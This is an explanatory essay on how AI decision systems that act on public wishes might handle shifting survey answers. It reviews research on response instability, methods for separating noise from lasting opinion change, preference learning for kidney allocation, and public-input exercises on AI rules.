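# How AI decision systems should weigh changeable public wishes against lasting interests

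## What an AI system does when it acts on a public's wishes

Some AI systems take the expressed wishes of a group of people as an input to decisions. A council might use one to plan bus routes, and a software company might consult the public on how its chatbot should answer political questions. The public's answers can change over a few months, after people discuss the question, or when the question is worded differently. The system's designers have to decide what it does when the answers change.

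A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, whether in a survey, a vote, a consultation or a choice between two options. An interest is what is good for a person, whether or not they say they want it. Some philosophers think what is good for a person depends on how their life feels to them, while others think it depends on what the person would want if they knew all the facts.

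People's stated preferences often match their interests, but a record of preferences does not show where the two differ. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such a record mixes lasting values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. A choice to put career ahead of relationships looks the same in the record whether it comes from ambition or from pressure by others. Economists have proposed excluding some choices, such as those people make while addicted. Edelman and colleagues object that somebody must still decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and the preferences themselves cannot determine which ones do.

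### An invented case: bus routes by monthly survey

Suppose a city's planning system surveys 1,000 residents every month, asking whether they would rather have a few routes with frequent buses or many routes with a bus every half hour. The budget covers only one of these networks. For a year, 54 per cent prefer the frequent network. Then the figure drops to 44 per cent.

Deferring means acting on the latest preference as stated. The system switches networks in the month of the drop. If the next survey comes back at 53 per cent, it switches again, and passengers who had rearranged their mornings must rearrange them again.

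Smoothing means acting on an average of stated preferences over time, so that short swings count for less. Suppose the figure stays at 44 per cent. With a twelve-month average, the city keeps the frequent network for four more months and gives it up in the fifth, when the average falls just below half. With a three-month average, it switches in the second month. A longer window protects passengers from flukes but makes them wait longer for a change they really want.

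Discounting a wish means giving a stated preference less weight because someone judges it unreliable or ill-informed. (Economists use "discounting" differently, for the lower value of future benefits.) Say the survey also asked which streets each network would serve. Of the 560 residents who now want many routes, 300 got this wrong, compared with 40 of the 440 who want frequent buses. If the system counts each mistaken respondent as half a person, a weight no resident chose, the frequent network wins by 420 to 410 instead of losing by 560 to 440.

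The designer can also put the survey aside and act on interests, for instance by keeping the frequent network because clinic records show that patients miss fewer appointments under it. Political theorists call this the choice between being a delegate, who does what people say they want, and a trustee, who uses their own judgment about what is best for people.

### Where the public's wishes enter

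Some systems take in the public's wishes once, as weights. Researchers show people pairs of cases, record which they pick, and give each feature of the cases a weight so that the weights reproduce the picks as closely as possible. Studies of kidney allocation have done this with pairs of patients. The bus planner could learn in the same way how many minutes of waiting people would accept to save a minute's walk. If opinion changes later, the weights stay the same until someone runs the study again.

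Learning from the public's judgements does not by itself let the public decide an AI system's rules. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates what those rules should be from the technique used to build them in. Learning from large numbers of individual judgements is a technique, and it works equally well on the judgements of a panel of ethicists.

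Other systems predict how people would vote or answer, so that nobody has to ask them each time. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* tests how well language models do this. A model receives a group's demographic profile and its real answers to earlier questions, then forecasts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new one. The testers compare this forecast with the group's real answers. They ask for percentages because even members of a narrow group, such as urban American women aged 36 to 45, disagree with each other. They warn that a government might try out a climate policy on simulated rural voters using a model that represents those voters badly.

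Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built and studied a working example, a public website described in *HABERMOLT*. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes. The agent can then join debates while the user is away. It writes the opinion it predicts the user would hold and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the winning statement from the rankings. The paper reports 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 debates.

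The agents' rankings decide which statement wins, but users can rewrite or withdraw anything an agent has written for them. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have left theirs unchanged because the agents represented their views accurately, or because they never checked.

There is some reason to suspect that the language model's own default view fills the gaps in the agents' notes. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (0.745 on a scale where 1 means identical) than opinions written after a fresh interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison is weak, however, because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews.

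The NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* plans an AI delegate that would itself cast votes in the online organisation that governs a blockchain network. Versions personalised to individual members would come later. One reply to the plan urged a limit on how much voting power members could give the delegate.

The British government gives AI a smaller job in official consultations. Its tool Consult labels each free-text answer as for or against the proposal, drafts a list of themes and assigns the answers to them. It does not forecast anyone's vote. *Consult*, the official record published by the science and technology ministry (DSIT) in May 2025, states that the tool makes no policy decisions. Civil servants review its output, can edit any of it, and write the consultation report themselves.

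Officials have since used Consult on a review of the water sector that drew more than 50,000 responses. According to the government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, experts spent 22 hours checking the result, and people still made the recommendations. The release also reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. On F1, a common measure of agreement, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, a modest lead over the 0.74 they scored against each other. *Consult* (2026), a notice from July 2026, offers departments a waiting list and gives 2027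 as the date for the full rollout across government.

Sorting can still affect the result. In an earlier test that DSIT describes, the tool's for-or-against labels matched a senior adviser's on about 85 per cent of answers, about as often as human labellers' did. When a consultation splits almost evenly, errors at that rate could change the reported majority if they mostly favoured one side.

The public's wishes can also shape the rules that an AI system follows. In an early trial, the AI company Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They cast 38,252 votes, which the company used to draw up 75 principles.

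OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more recent exercise involving the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of contested prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the written rules. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

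Researchers, partly with the help of AI, then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a standing process in which any employee can propose a change, staff from across the company approve changes, and public feedback is one input among several. The public's role is therefore advisory. Users can override defaults such as tone, but not the hard rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic risk and physical harm. OpenAI also acknowledges that its method does not yet capture how principles shift over time.

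### Why a public is harder to follow than one person

A system that serves one person can ask why that person's wish has changed, and the new arrangement applies to the person who asked for it. When a system serves a public, it usually receives only a vote count without the reasons behind it, and a change to bus service, for example, also affects the residents who voted against it.

Members can disagree so deeply that no single output satisfies everyone. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined what OpenAI's participants wanted from each answer. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers also condensed each prompt's criteria, about 15 on average, into a list of at most four that were compatible and highly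 rated. They acknowledge that this list often reflects the dominant views in the group.

They then turned the criteria into scores and tested those scores on new answers. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering on about 75 per cent of pairs, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Part of the gap arises because averaging removes individual quirks, but a designer who looked only at the 75 per cent would still overestimate how many people the system suits.

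One group's wish can also harm another group. Suppose daytime commuters are a majority and want the city to cut late buses to pay for more at rush hour. Unlike a single traveller who gives up their own late bus in exchange, the majority would be taking away a bus that someone else needs, such as a cleaner whose shift ends at midnight. Steingrüber and Baum consider whether an AI system's rules could coerce people in this way, and whether giving everyone affected a say would make the coercion legitimate. They find serious difficulties in showing that it would.

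Totals can also mislead a system about how much opinion has changed. If 510 of 1,000 residents want the frequent network, 20 people changing sides are enough to turn the majority into a minority, and a system that defers to the majority will rebuild the network. If each survey reaches a different 1,000 people, the result can change without anyone changing sides. The total can stay the same while opinions change, as when 150 residents switch in each direction.

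### The questions a designer has to answer

When the monthly figure changes, the designer needs to know why before choosing a response. The order of the questions matters because the answer to an early one can make later questions pointless.

1. Is the change random? People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days for no reason that matters, and samples vary. If repeated surveys would swing this far with nothing changed, there is no new wish to follow.
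2. Is it due to wording? "Fewer routes" and "more frequent buses" can describe the same network. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) stresses that the context of a decision shapes preferences and that polls and their AI successors seldom capture them objectively.
3. Is it due to changed policy? Once the city has doubled its rush-hour buses, fewer people will ask for more of them, although they may want exactly the service they wanted before.
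4. Is it the result of reflection? Edelman and colleagues distinguish a change that a person would endorse after further thought from drift under pressure or manipulation. Both can produce the same survey figure.
5. Did the system cause it? If the planner cuts a route and its passengers buy cars, the next survey will show less demand for buses, and the planner will be following its own earlier decision. Low and colleagues met a related problem on their site, where they could not tell whether a user who edited an opinion was correcting the agent or had changed their mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. They suggest asking the user which it was at the moment of the edit.

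The next step is to choose a rule for responding to changes in public wishes. Random movement is a reason to smooth the data, and a change that people have thought through is a reason to defer to them, but a single ten-point drop may include some of each. The choice also depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo. A city can restore an old timetable within weeks, but it cannot easily get back a depot it has sold.

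## Measuring how much of the change in answers is random

Response instability is the share of people who answer the same question differently when asked again with nothing relevant changed. For questions with two possible answers, it is usually about a quarter. Jenke and King (2026) point out in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that researchers have found roughly that figure for at least 75 years. If the bus planner kept a file on each resident and logged every changed answer as a change of mind, many of the entries would be wrong.

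What a designer should do about unstable answers depends on their cause, and political scientists have argued about the cause since the 1960s.

### Why people answer the same question differently

The argument began with the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith (1981) explains his reasoning in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute. People's answers to the same policy question two years apart had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier answers predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 that they did not help predict them. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have been less alike than answers two years apart, but the correlations were typically just as high. Converse inferred that some people had real, unchanging opinions on an issue,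 while the rest had none and picked an answer more or less at random, to oblige the interviewer or hide their ignorance.

If this account is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so the switchers' 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. On a question about the government's role in power and housing, this prediction held almost perfectly. On other questions it came close, and the small discrepancy suggested that a few people really had changed their minds.

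Smith agrees that surveys hide many people with no opinion. In a 1978 survey, 4.7 per cent of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, but 22.4 per cent did so when interviewers offered "don't know" as an option. But Smith doubts that the public divides neatly into people with and without opinions. Someone who first thinks about an issue during the interview may still give a sincere answer.

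*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) reanalysed Converse's data and blamed the survey questions for people's inconsistent answers. On this view, people have stable opinions, but vague questions and answer categories make those opinions hard to report. A resident who mildly supports a bus plan might choose "agree" one month and "not sure" the next. When Achen estimated and corrected for the effect of this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

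This correction removes random variation whatever its source, so it would make even the answers of people who were guessing look more stable. Zaller and Feldman (1992) make a related complaint in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argue that so-called measurement error accounts for half or more of the variation in answers to a typical opinion question, and that nobody had explained what it consisted of.

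In their own theory, most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. People answer by averaging those that come to mind at that moment, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. One teacher they interviewed gave opposite answers a month apart, with real reasons both times. In May 1987 the teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, and a month later wanted spending cut because government was too big, without mentioning schools.

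To test the theory, interviewers asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered. On whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, 91 per cent of those whose considerations all favoured the same side gave the same answer a month later, compared with 50 per cent of those whose considerations were evenly balanced. The balanced group had only seven members, and people who switched may have made up reasons to fit each answer. When interviewers collected the considerations before the answer, the gap was smaller, at 88 per cent against 63. The considerations people raised in a single interview barely predicted who would switch, so a planner could not identify which residents would switch by asking them once how torn they felt.

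Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, trace stable answers to knowing which of two parties or candidates stands further to the left on each issue. To reduce noise, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions. The correlation between these averages from one interview to another was 0.82 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.34 among people who got all four wrong. The same person also tended to give more stable answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on those where they didn't.

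Knowing the parties' positions usually made people's answers more stable only if they also agreed with their own party. On abortion and a few other familiar issues, however, even people who did not know the positions gave moderately stable answers. Freeder and colleagues estimate that about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They do not settle whether people choose a party to match their views or adopt views to match their party. If many people adopt their party's views, a system that gave extra weight to stable answers would partly be giving extra weight to party loyalty.

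The bus planner would need a different remedy under each theory. If Achen is right, the city should rewrite its question. If Converse is right, it should find out which residents have no opinion and stop counting their guesses. If Zaller and Feldman are right, a single answer is a small sample of what a resident thinks, so the city would learn more by asking several times.

### Asking the same question twice in one survey

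Random change in answers is hard to measure. If researchers wait months before asking again, people may have learned something that changed their minds, but if they ask again at once, people may remember and repeat their first answer. Some people also drop out between interviews, and their answers may be less stable than those of people who stay.

Jenke and King avoid most of these problems by repeating a question within one survey. In their standard version, a respondent chooses between two options, such as two election candidates, each described by a list of features. The respondent then makes several similar choices before the original pair appears again. A few minutes is too short for much to change, and the choices in between make the first pair hard to remember. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Some may have noticed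 without saying so, but Jenke and King report that other checks on memory led to the same conclusion.

Across 53 surveys over three years, an average of 23.0 per cent of respondents changed their answer. If everyone had flipped a coin, the figure would have been 50 per cent. For comparison, Jenke and King re-examined a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, who were asked twice, a month apart, how they would vote. Allowing for people who dropped out, between 11 and 33 per cent gave a different answer the second time. The middle of that range is 22 per cent, so instability seems to have stayed about the same despite decades of improvement in survey methods.

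Their experiments on wording support the same conclusion. They took four questions from a major American election survey and randomly gave people either the original or an improved version. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In other experiments, they asked the same lead-in question before the main question both times, so that people would have similar thoughts in mind. This also made almost no difference.

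Better wording can still make a survey more accurate. If a loaded word pushes 10 per cent of people towards one answer, removing it will correct the total. But the word pushed people the same way both times they were asked, so removing it may not make their two answers agree more often. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether the result depends on the wording.

These results don't entirely refute Achen's explanation, because people's answers were less stable on harder questions. Jenke and King compared 11 questions that took people different lengths of time to answer. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53 per cent changed their answer to a long question that asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. That figure overstates the instability, since two random answers on a seven-point scale would differ 86 per cent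 of the time. Still, Jenke and King advise researchers to ask simpler questions in everyday language. The four rewrites may have failed because they left the questions about as demanding as before.

Attention also affects how stable people's answers are. When Jenke and King randomly limited people to two seconds per choice, the answers were about as unstable as coin flips. With six seconds, instability fell to 26 per cent. In a separate comparison without time limits, it levelled off at 22 per cent among people who took about ten seconds. People whose eyes, tracked by web camera, took very different routes across the question the second time were also more likely to change their answer.

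If a planner dropped the least reliable respondents or gave them less weight, young and worried residents would have less influence. The instability rate was 21 per cent among people with nothing on their minds and 13 percentage points higher among people who were very preoccupied with worries about such things as money, health or family. It was 11 points higher among the youngest adults than among the oldest. Jenke and King recommend filtering out some respondents, but they warn that the results then describe only the people who remain. Researchers who want to describe everyone must make up for the missing groups, for example by surveying more people like them.

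Simulated respondents would hide the randomness in people's answers. Jenke and King used Anthropic's model Claude to create 1,500 simulated respondents who matched their human sample on age, income, politics and other characteristics. The simulated respondents answered much more consistently than the people did. A city that replaced its survey with a language model's forecasts could conclude that residents' opinions were firmer than they are.

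### From instability to an error rate

Suppose a resident chooses the frequent network with probability p each time the city asks, and that each answer is independent of the last. There are two ways to give different answers. The resident can choose the frequent network and then the other one, with probability p(1 − p), or choose them in the opposite order, with probability (1 − p)p. Adding these gives

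instability = 2p(1 − p).

Instability is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 0.5 for someone who flips a coin. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, if 80 per cent of a person's considerations are on one side and they answer from whichever single one comes to mind, their instability would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32.

The formula can also be used to estimate p from the instability. An instability of 23 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.87, so if everyone were equally unreliable, each person would depart from their usual answer about 13 per cent of the time. But instability would also be 23 per cent if 46 per cent of people flipped coins and the other 54 per cent always gave the same answer, as in Converse's account. Asking a question only twice cannot distinguish these two publics.

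Jenke and King think that much of the randomness is a basic feature of human decision-making, which no survey can fully remove. To test this, they ran eight experiments in which they told people how likely each option was to be the better one. In the first, respondents read that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, and a one in four chance that Candidate B was. Knowing nothing else about the candidates, they had to choose A or B for each of four offices. Someone who always votes for A has a 75 per cent chance of being right on each vote, while someone who votes for A at random three-quarters of the time has only a 62.5 per cent chance. Yet 45 per cent of respondents voted for A for some offices and B for others.

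Later versions made B the better candidate, let people divide ten votes within one election, checked that they had understood the instructions, or changed the odds. Between 45 and 66 per cent of respondents mixed their choices, with an average of 50.5 per cent. Jenke and King count all of them as choosing stochastically, or partly at random. Psychologists have often observed probability matching, in which people and other animals choose an option about as often as it is likely to be right.

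However, people may mix their votes deliberately rather than at random. A voter might split ten votes seven to three as a hedge, and would then split them the same way if asked again. The experiments show that about half of people do not always pick the option more likely to be better, but they are weaker evidence that these people would change their answers from one survey to the next.

The conclusion that people have stable preferences also rests partly on a definition. Jenke and King define a preference as whichever option is better for the respondent, and treat it as fixed unless something relevant changes. A preference in this sense is closer to an interest than to a wish. Under this definition, even a resident who has never thought about buses has a stable preference between the two networks, and any inconsistency in their answers counts as noise. Jenke and King have other reasons to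 believe that people hold real views on major issues. Thousands of surveys have found systematic patterns in public opinion, and determined attempts to change people's views usually fail. But they accept that their results would look the same if people formed their judgements on the spot from whatever came to mind, as Zaller and Feldman believe.

### Separating noise from lasting change

Two surveys cannot show whether someone who changed their answer has changed their mind for good, but a third survey helps. Random errors weaken the correlation between any two surveys by the same amount, however far apart they are. But lasting changes accumulate, so answers to the first and third surveys are less alike than answers to consecutive surveys.

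The sociologist David Heise published a method based on this idea in 1969. Let r12 be the correlation between answers to surveys 1 and 2, and define r23 and r13 in the same way. Let R be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences of opinion. Finally, let s12 and s23 be the stability of people's real opinions, which is how strongly those opinions correlate from one survey to the next. If reliability is the same each time and the errors are unrelated, then

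r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23.

Multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 cancels the stabilities and leaves

R = r12 × r23 / r13.

Suppose the correlations are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45. Reliability is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.45, or about 0.56. The stability of real opinions from survey 1 to survey 2 is 0.50 / 0.56, or about 0.90. Most of the inconsistency is noise, but some opinions have changed. The table shows how much these estimates depend on the correlation between the first and last surveys.

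| r12 | r23 | r13 | Reliability | Stability from survey 1 to survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The method attributes all the inconsistency to noise when all three correlations are equal, as Converse roughly found, and all of it to real change when r13 is 0.25.

Small sampling errors can change the estimates considerably. With 1,000 respondents, a measured r13 of 0.45 could easily be 0.40 or 0.50 in the whole population, so stability could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00 even if the other correlations were exactly right. Feldman (1990) also points out in *Measuring Issue Preferences* that three surveys are not enough to check whether the model is right. The method estimates three unknowns from three correlations, so it can nearly always find values that fit. Feldman used a panel interviewed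 five times and found evidence for both Converse's account and the measurement-error account, which suggested that neither was adequate alone.

Heise's method assumes that people carry each change of opinion forward until something changes it again. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested that assumption against the idea that adults have settled dispositions, so their answers vary around a usual level and return to it. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed people three times over four years.

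Kiley and Vaisey predict each person's third answer from a weighted average of the first two. The weight on the second answer is 0.5 if people only vary around a settled disposition, since both answers are then equally good guides, and it moves towards 1 if people make lasting changes, since the second answer is then the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for about 40 per cent of the questions. Across all the questions, most of the weights were between 0.5 and 0.6, and for most questions they estimated that under 1 per cent of people had made a lasting change.

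One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would be expected to give their new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. They take the 18 extra people as the evidence of lasting change. That is probably an undercount, because some of the people who really changed would be among the 129. If everyone who really changed stuck to the new answer and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, about 37 people changed for good, which is only 1.6 per cent of respondents.

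A weight near 0.5 does not always mean that hardly anyone has changed. The correlations of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45 from the earlier example give a weight of 0.58, which is typical of Kiley and Vaisey's questions. Yet under Heise's assumptions, the correlation between people's real opinions falls to 0.81 over the full period. The two readings differ partly because measurement error pulls the weight towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Their results are good evidence that most changed answers do not last, but gradual change may be more common than the figure of under 1 per cent suggests.

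*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) is a follow-up that uses a different statistical method. Vaisey and Kiley analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave them 536 sets of answers. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of these sets, a model of lasting change fitted better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. People with settled dispositions may still give different answers each time.

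The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change during a period when political leaders were also changing their positions. On some questions, younger adults were more likely than older ones to make lasting changes. Confidence in the executive branch also showed lasting change, but mainly in the group interviewed before and after the change of president in 2009. Those people were judging a different administration, so their answers could change even if their standards had not.

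When one resident changes their answer about buses, then, the best first guess is that the change is temporary, so the planner should ask again before recording a new opinion. That guess is less reliable just after the city introduces a new network, because the national surveys mostly covered familiar issues and residents would still be learning how the new routes work.

### What random answers do to a majority

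When a survey asks people to choose between two options, random errors do not cancel out, even in a large sample, because the larger side has more people who can answer wrongly. Jenke and King note that random error in such answers biases the results.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents truly favour the frequent network, and everyone gives the wrong answer 13 per cent of the time. Of the 600, 522 say they want the frequent network, as do 52 of the 400 who really want more routes. The survey shows 574 supporters, or 57.4 per cent instead of 60. Surveying a million residents would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 57.4 per cent.

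If e is the error rate, random answers multiply a majority's distance from 50 per cent by 1 − 2e, so an error rate of 13 per cent leaves about three-quarters of that distance. This matters most when a decision requires more than a simple majority. If the city may sell a bus depot only with 60 per cent support, true support of 62 per cent would appear as 58.9 per cent and the sale would fail.

The city could estimate this effect by asking the question twice in one survey. If D is the measured instability and everyone is equally error-prone, 1 − 2e equals the square root of 1 − 2D. If D is 0.23, this is about 0.73. Dividing the survey's 7.4-point distance from 50 by 0.73 gives a distance of about 10 points, which recovers the true figure of 60 per cent.

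The correction would be wrong for a public of the kind Converse described. If 46 per cent of residents answer as if flipping a coin, and 60 per cent of the others favour the frequent network, the survey shows 55.4 per cent in favour. Answers are as unstable as before, and the correction would give 57 per cent. This is too low for the residents who have an opinion, whose true figure is 60 per cent, and the others have no true figure to recover.

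Random answers can reverse a majority if one side makes more errors. Suppose 52 per cent of residents favour the frequent network but answer wrongly 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because many of them are young or preoccupied. If the other residents answer wrongly only 10 per cent of the time, the survey will show 46.4 per cent support for the frequent network.

Random variation would not explain a sudden drop from 54 to 44 per cent. If the city surveys a new random sample of 1,000 people each month, chance alone will usually move the result by no more than about 4.4 points. If it surveys the same 1,000 people each month and 23 per cent of them switch answers at random, the switches in each direction will mostly cancel out, and the result will usually move by no more than about 3 points. Random answers also make real changes look smaller. If the 13 per cent error rate applies to everyone,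 a measured drop of 10 points would correspond to a true drop of nearly 14.

A drop that large could still be temporary. Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions allows for events that move many people's answers at once and then lose their effect. A week of breakdowns on the busiest route could be such an event for a bus survey.

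## Training a system on answers that change between sessions

The bus planner can survey residents again before it rebuilds the network, but designers who learn weights from paired choices usually question people only once. In several studies of what happens when the answers change, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes an early attempt to build such weights into an algorithm that matches donors with patients. The researchers tested it only on simulated patients and noted that a real exchange would need to describe patients in more detail, such as by using more than two values for age.

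### From paired choices to weights

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure as a loop in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. After each choice, the system finds the weights that best fit all the choices so far, then shows the next pair.

The usual way to fit the weights is the Bradley-Terry model. Each patient gets a score, which is the sum of their features multiplied by the weights. The further apart the two scores are, the more likely the person is to pick the patient with the higher one. In symbols,

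ln(P(A) / P(B)) = w1(a1 − b1) + w2(a2 − b2) + …

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing patient A and patient B, a1 and b1 are their values on the first feature, and w1 is the weight of that feature. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. When the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the person picks A 73 per cent of the time, and when it is 2 higher, 88 per cent.

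Take an invented participant, Rosa, and just two features: the number of dependent children and the decades of life a patient would gain. In all 60 of her pairs, patient A has one more child than patient B. In 30 of them B would gain one decade more than A, and in the other 30 B would gain two decades more. Rosa picks the parent in 24 of the first 30 pairs, which is odds of 4 to 1, and in 15 of the second 30, which is even odds. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so

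w(child) − w(decade) = 1.39

w(child) − 2 × w(decade) = 0.

The weight of a decade is therefore 1.39 and the weight of a child is 2.77. To Rosa, one child counts as much as 20 years of life. A system using these weights gives the kidney to the parent unless the other patient would gain over 20 more years of life than the parent. Real studies use more features and more varied pairs, so a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

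### How often people change their choice of patient

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two small studies in which people judged 60 pairs of patients a session for up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 and 52 people). Six pairs appeared in every session, with the features in a different order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen.

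People departed from their usual choice about 1 per cent of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 10 to 14 per cent of the time on the four pairs that divided people most. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study always made their usual choice.

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. When people in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, they reversed it on fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated pairs. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They also changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designers, because close calls reveal the most about where a person's preference shifts from one patient to the other.

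Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with far more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who had completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session.

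On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They switched more often when, for example, one patient was childless and obese with no convictions, and the other was a parent of three of normal weight with two convictions for serious crimes.

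Keswani and colleagues call this figure response instability, but it is not the share of people who answer differently when asked twice. If everyone strayed equally often, a figure of 6 to 20 per cent would mean that roughly 11 to 32 per cent of people answer differently the second time. Jenke and King's average of 23 per cent falls within that range, so choices about who gets a kidney seem to be about as unstable as ordinary survey answers.

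The figure for the general public could be even higher, because the people who stayed in the study may have been more careful than those who left. The analysis covers fewer than three in ten recruits, and only 132 people finished all five sessions. The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients, and doctors allocating real kidneys might behave differently. Those who finished took a little over eight days on average, so the study could not detect changes in people's convictions over years.

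Keswani and colleagues found that people switched more on pairs that were difficult according to their own weights, and concluded that the switching is not just random noise. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose weights never change, because close scores make the choice nearly a coin flip. A better test is to compare switching within a session of about 22 minutes with switching over a week. If the rates were the same, there would have been little lasting change. The overall figure combines both kinds of repeat.

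### A changed answer and a changed way of deciding

Rosa could switch on a close call while caring about children and years of life exactly as much as before. To find out whether people had changed how they decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers. They applied each person's session models to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the models agreed, allowing for chance:

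(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.7. Keswani and colleagues call low agreement "model instability". Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then divided participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

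| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Agree more | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Agree less | 49 | Did the same, but spread their weight more widely at first |
| Less steady | Agree more | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Less steady | Agree less | 153 | Used the most features and shifted the weights a lot |

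Splitting participants at the median means about half are labeled unstable, no matter how stable people are overall. The model score is also a sum over consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for the number of sessions, people who attended fewer were more likely to be labeled unstable.

A more serious problem is that 60 answers give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule, such as favouring whoever had waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 88 to 90 per cent of pairs. For real people the figure was 80 to 85 per cent, so more than half of the disagreement could have arisen without anyone changing. Even so, models of the same real person from different sessions agreed only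 5 to 7 percentage points more often than models of two different people.

The invented participants never chose at random. Someone with fixed weights who sometimes chose at random would produce session models that differ more than theirs. In their simulations, Keswani and colleagues distinguish response noise, where the weights are fixed but the person makes errors when comparing two patients, from preference noise, where the weights themselves vary from one question to the next. The 153 people in the least stable group could have had either kind of noise, or could have changed their minds. They answered faster than the group whose answers were unsteady but whose models agreed, which suggests they gave their answers less thought.

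These people's answers were also the hardest to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model on 80 per cent of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When they trained a language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but every group's error rate was higher than with the first model.

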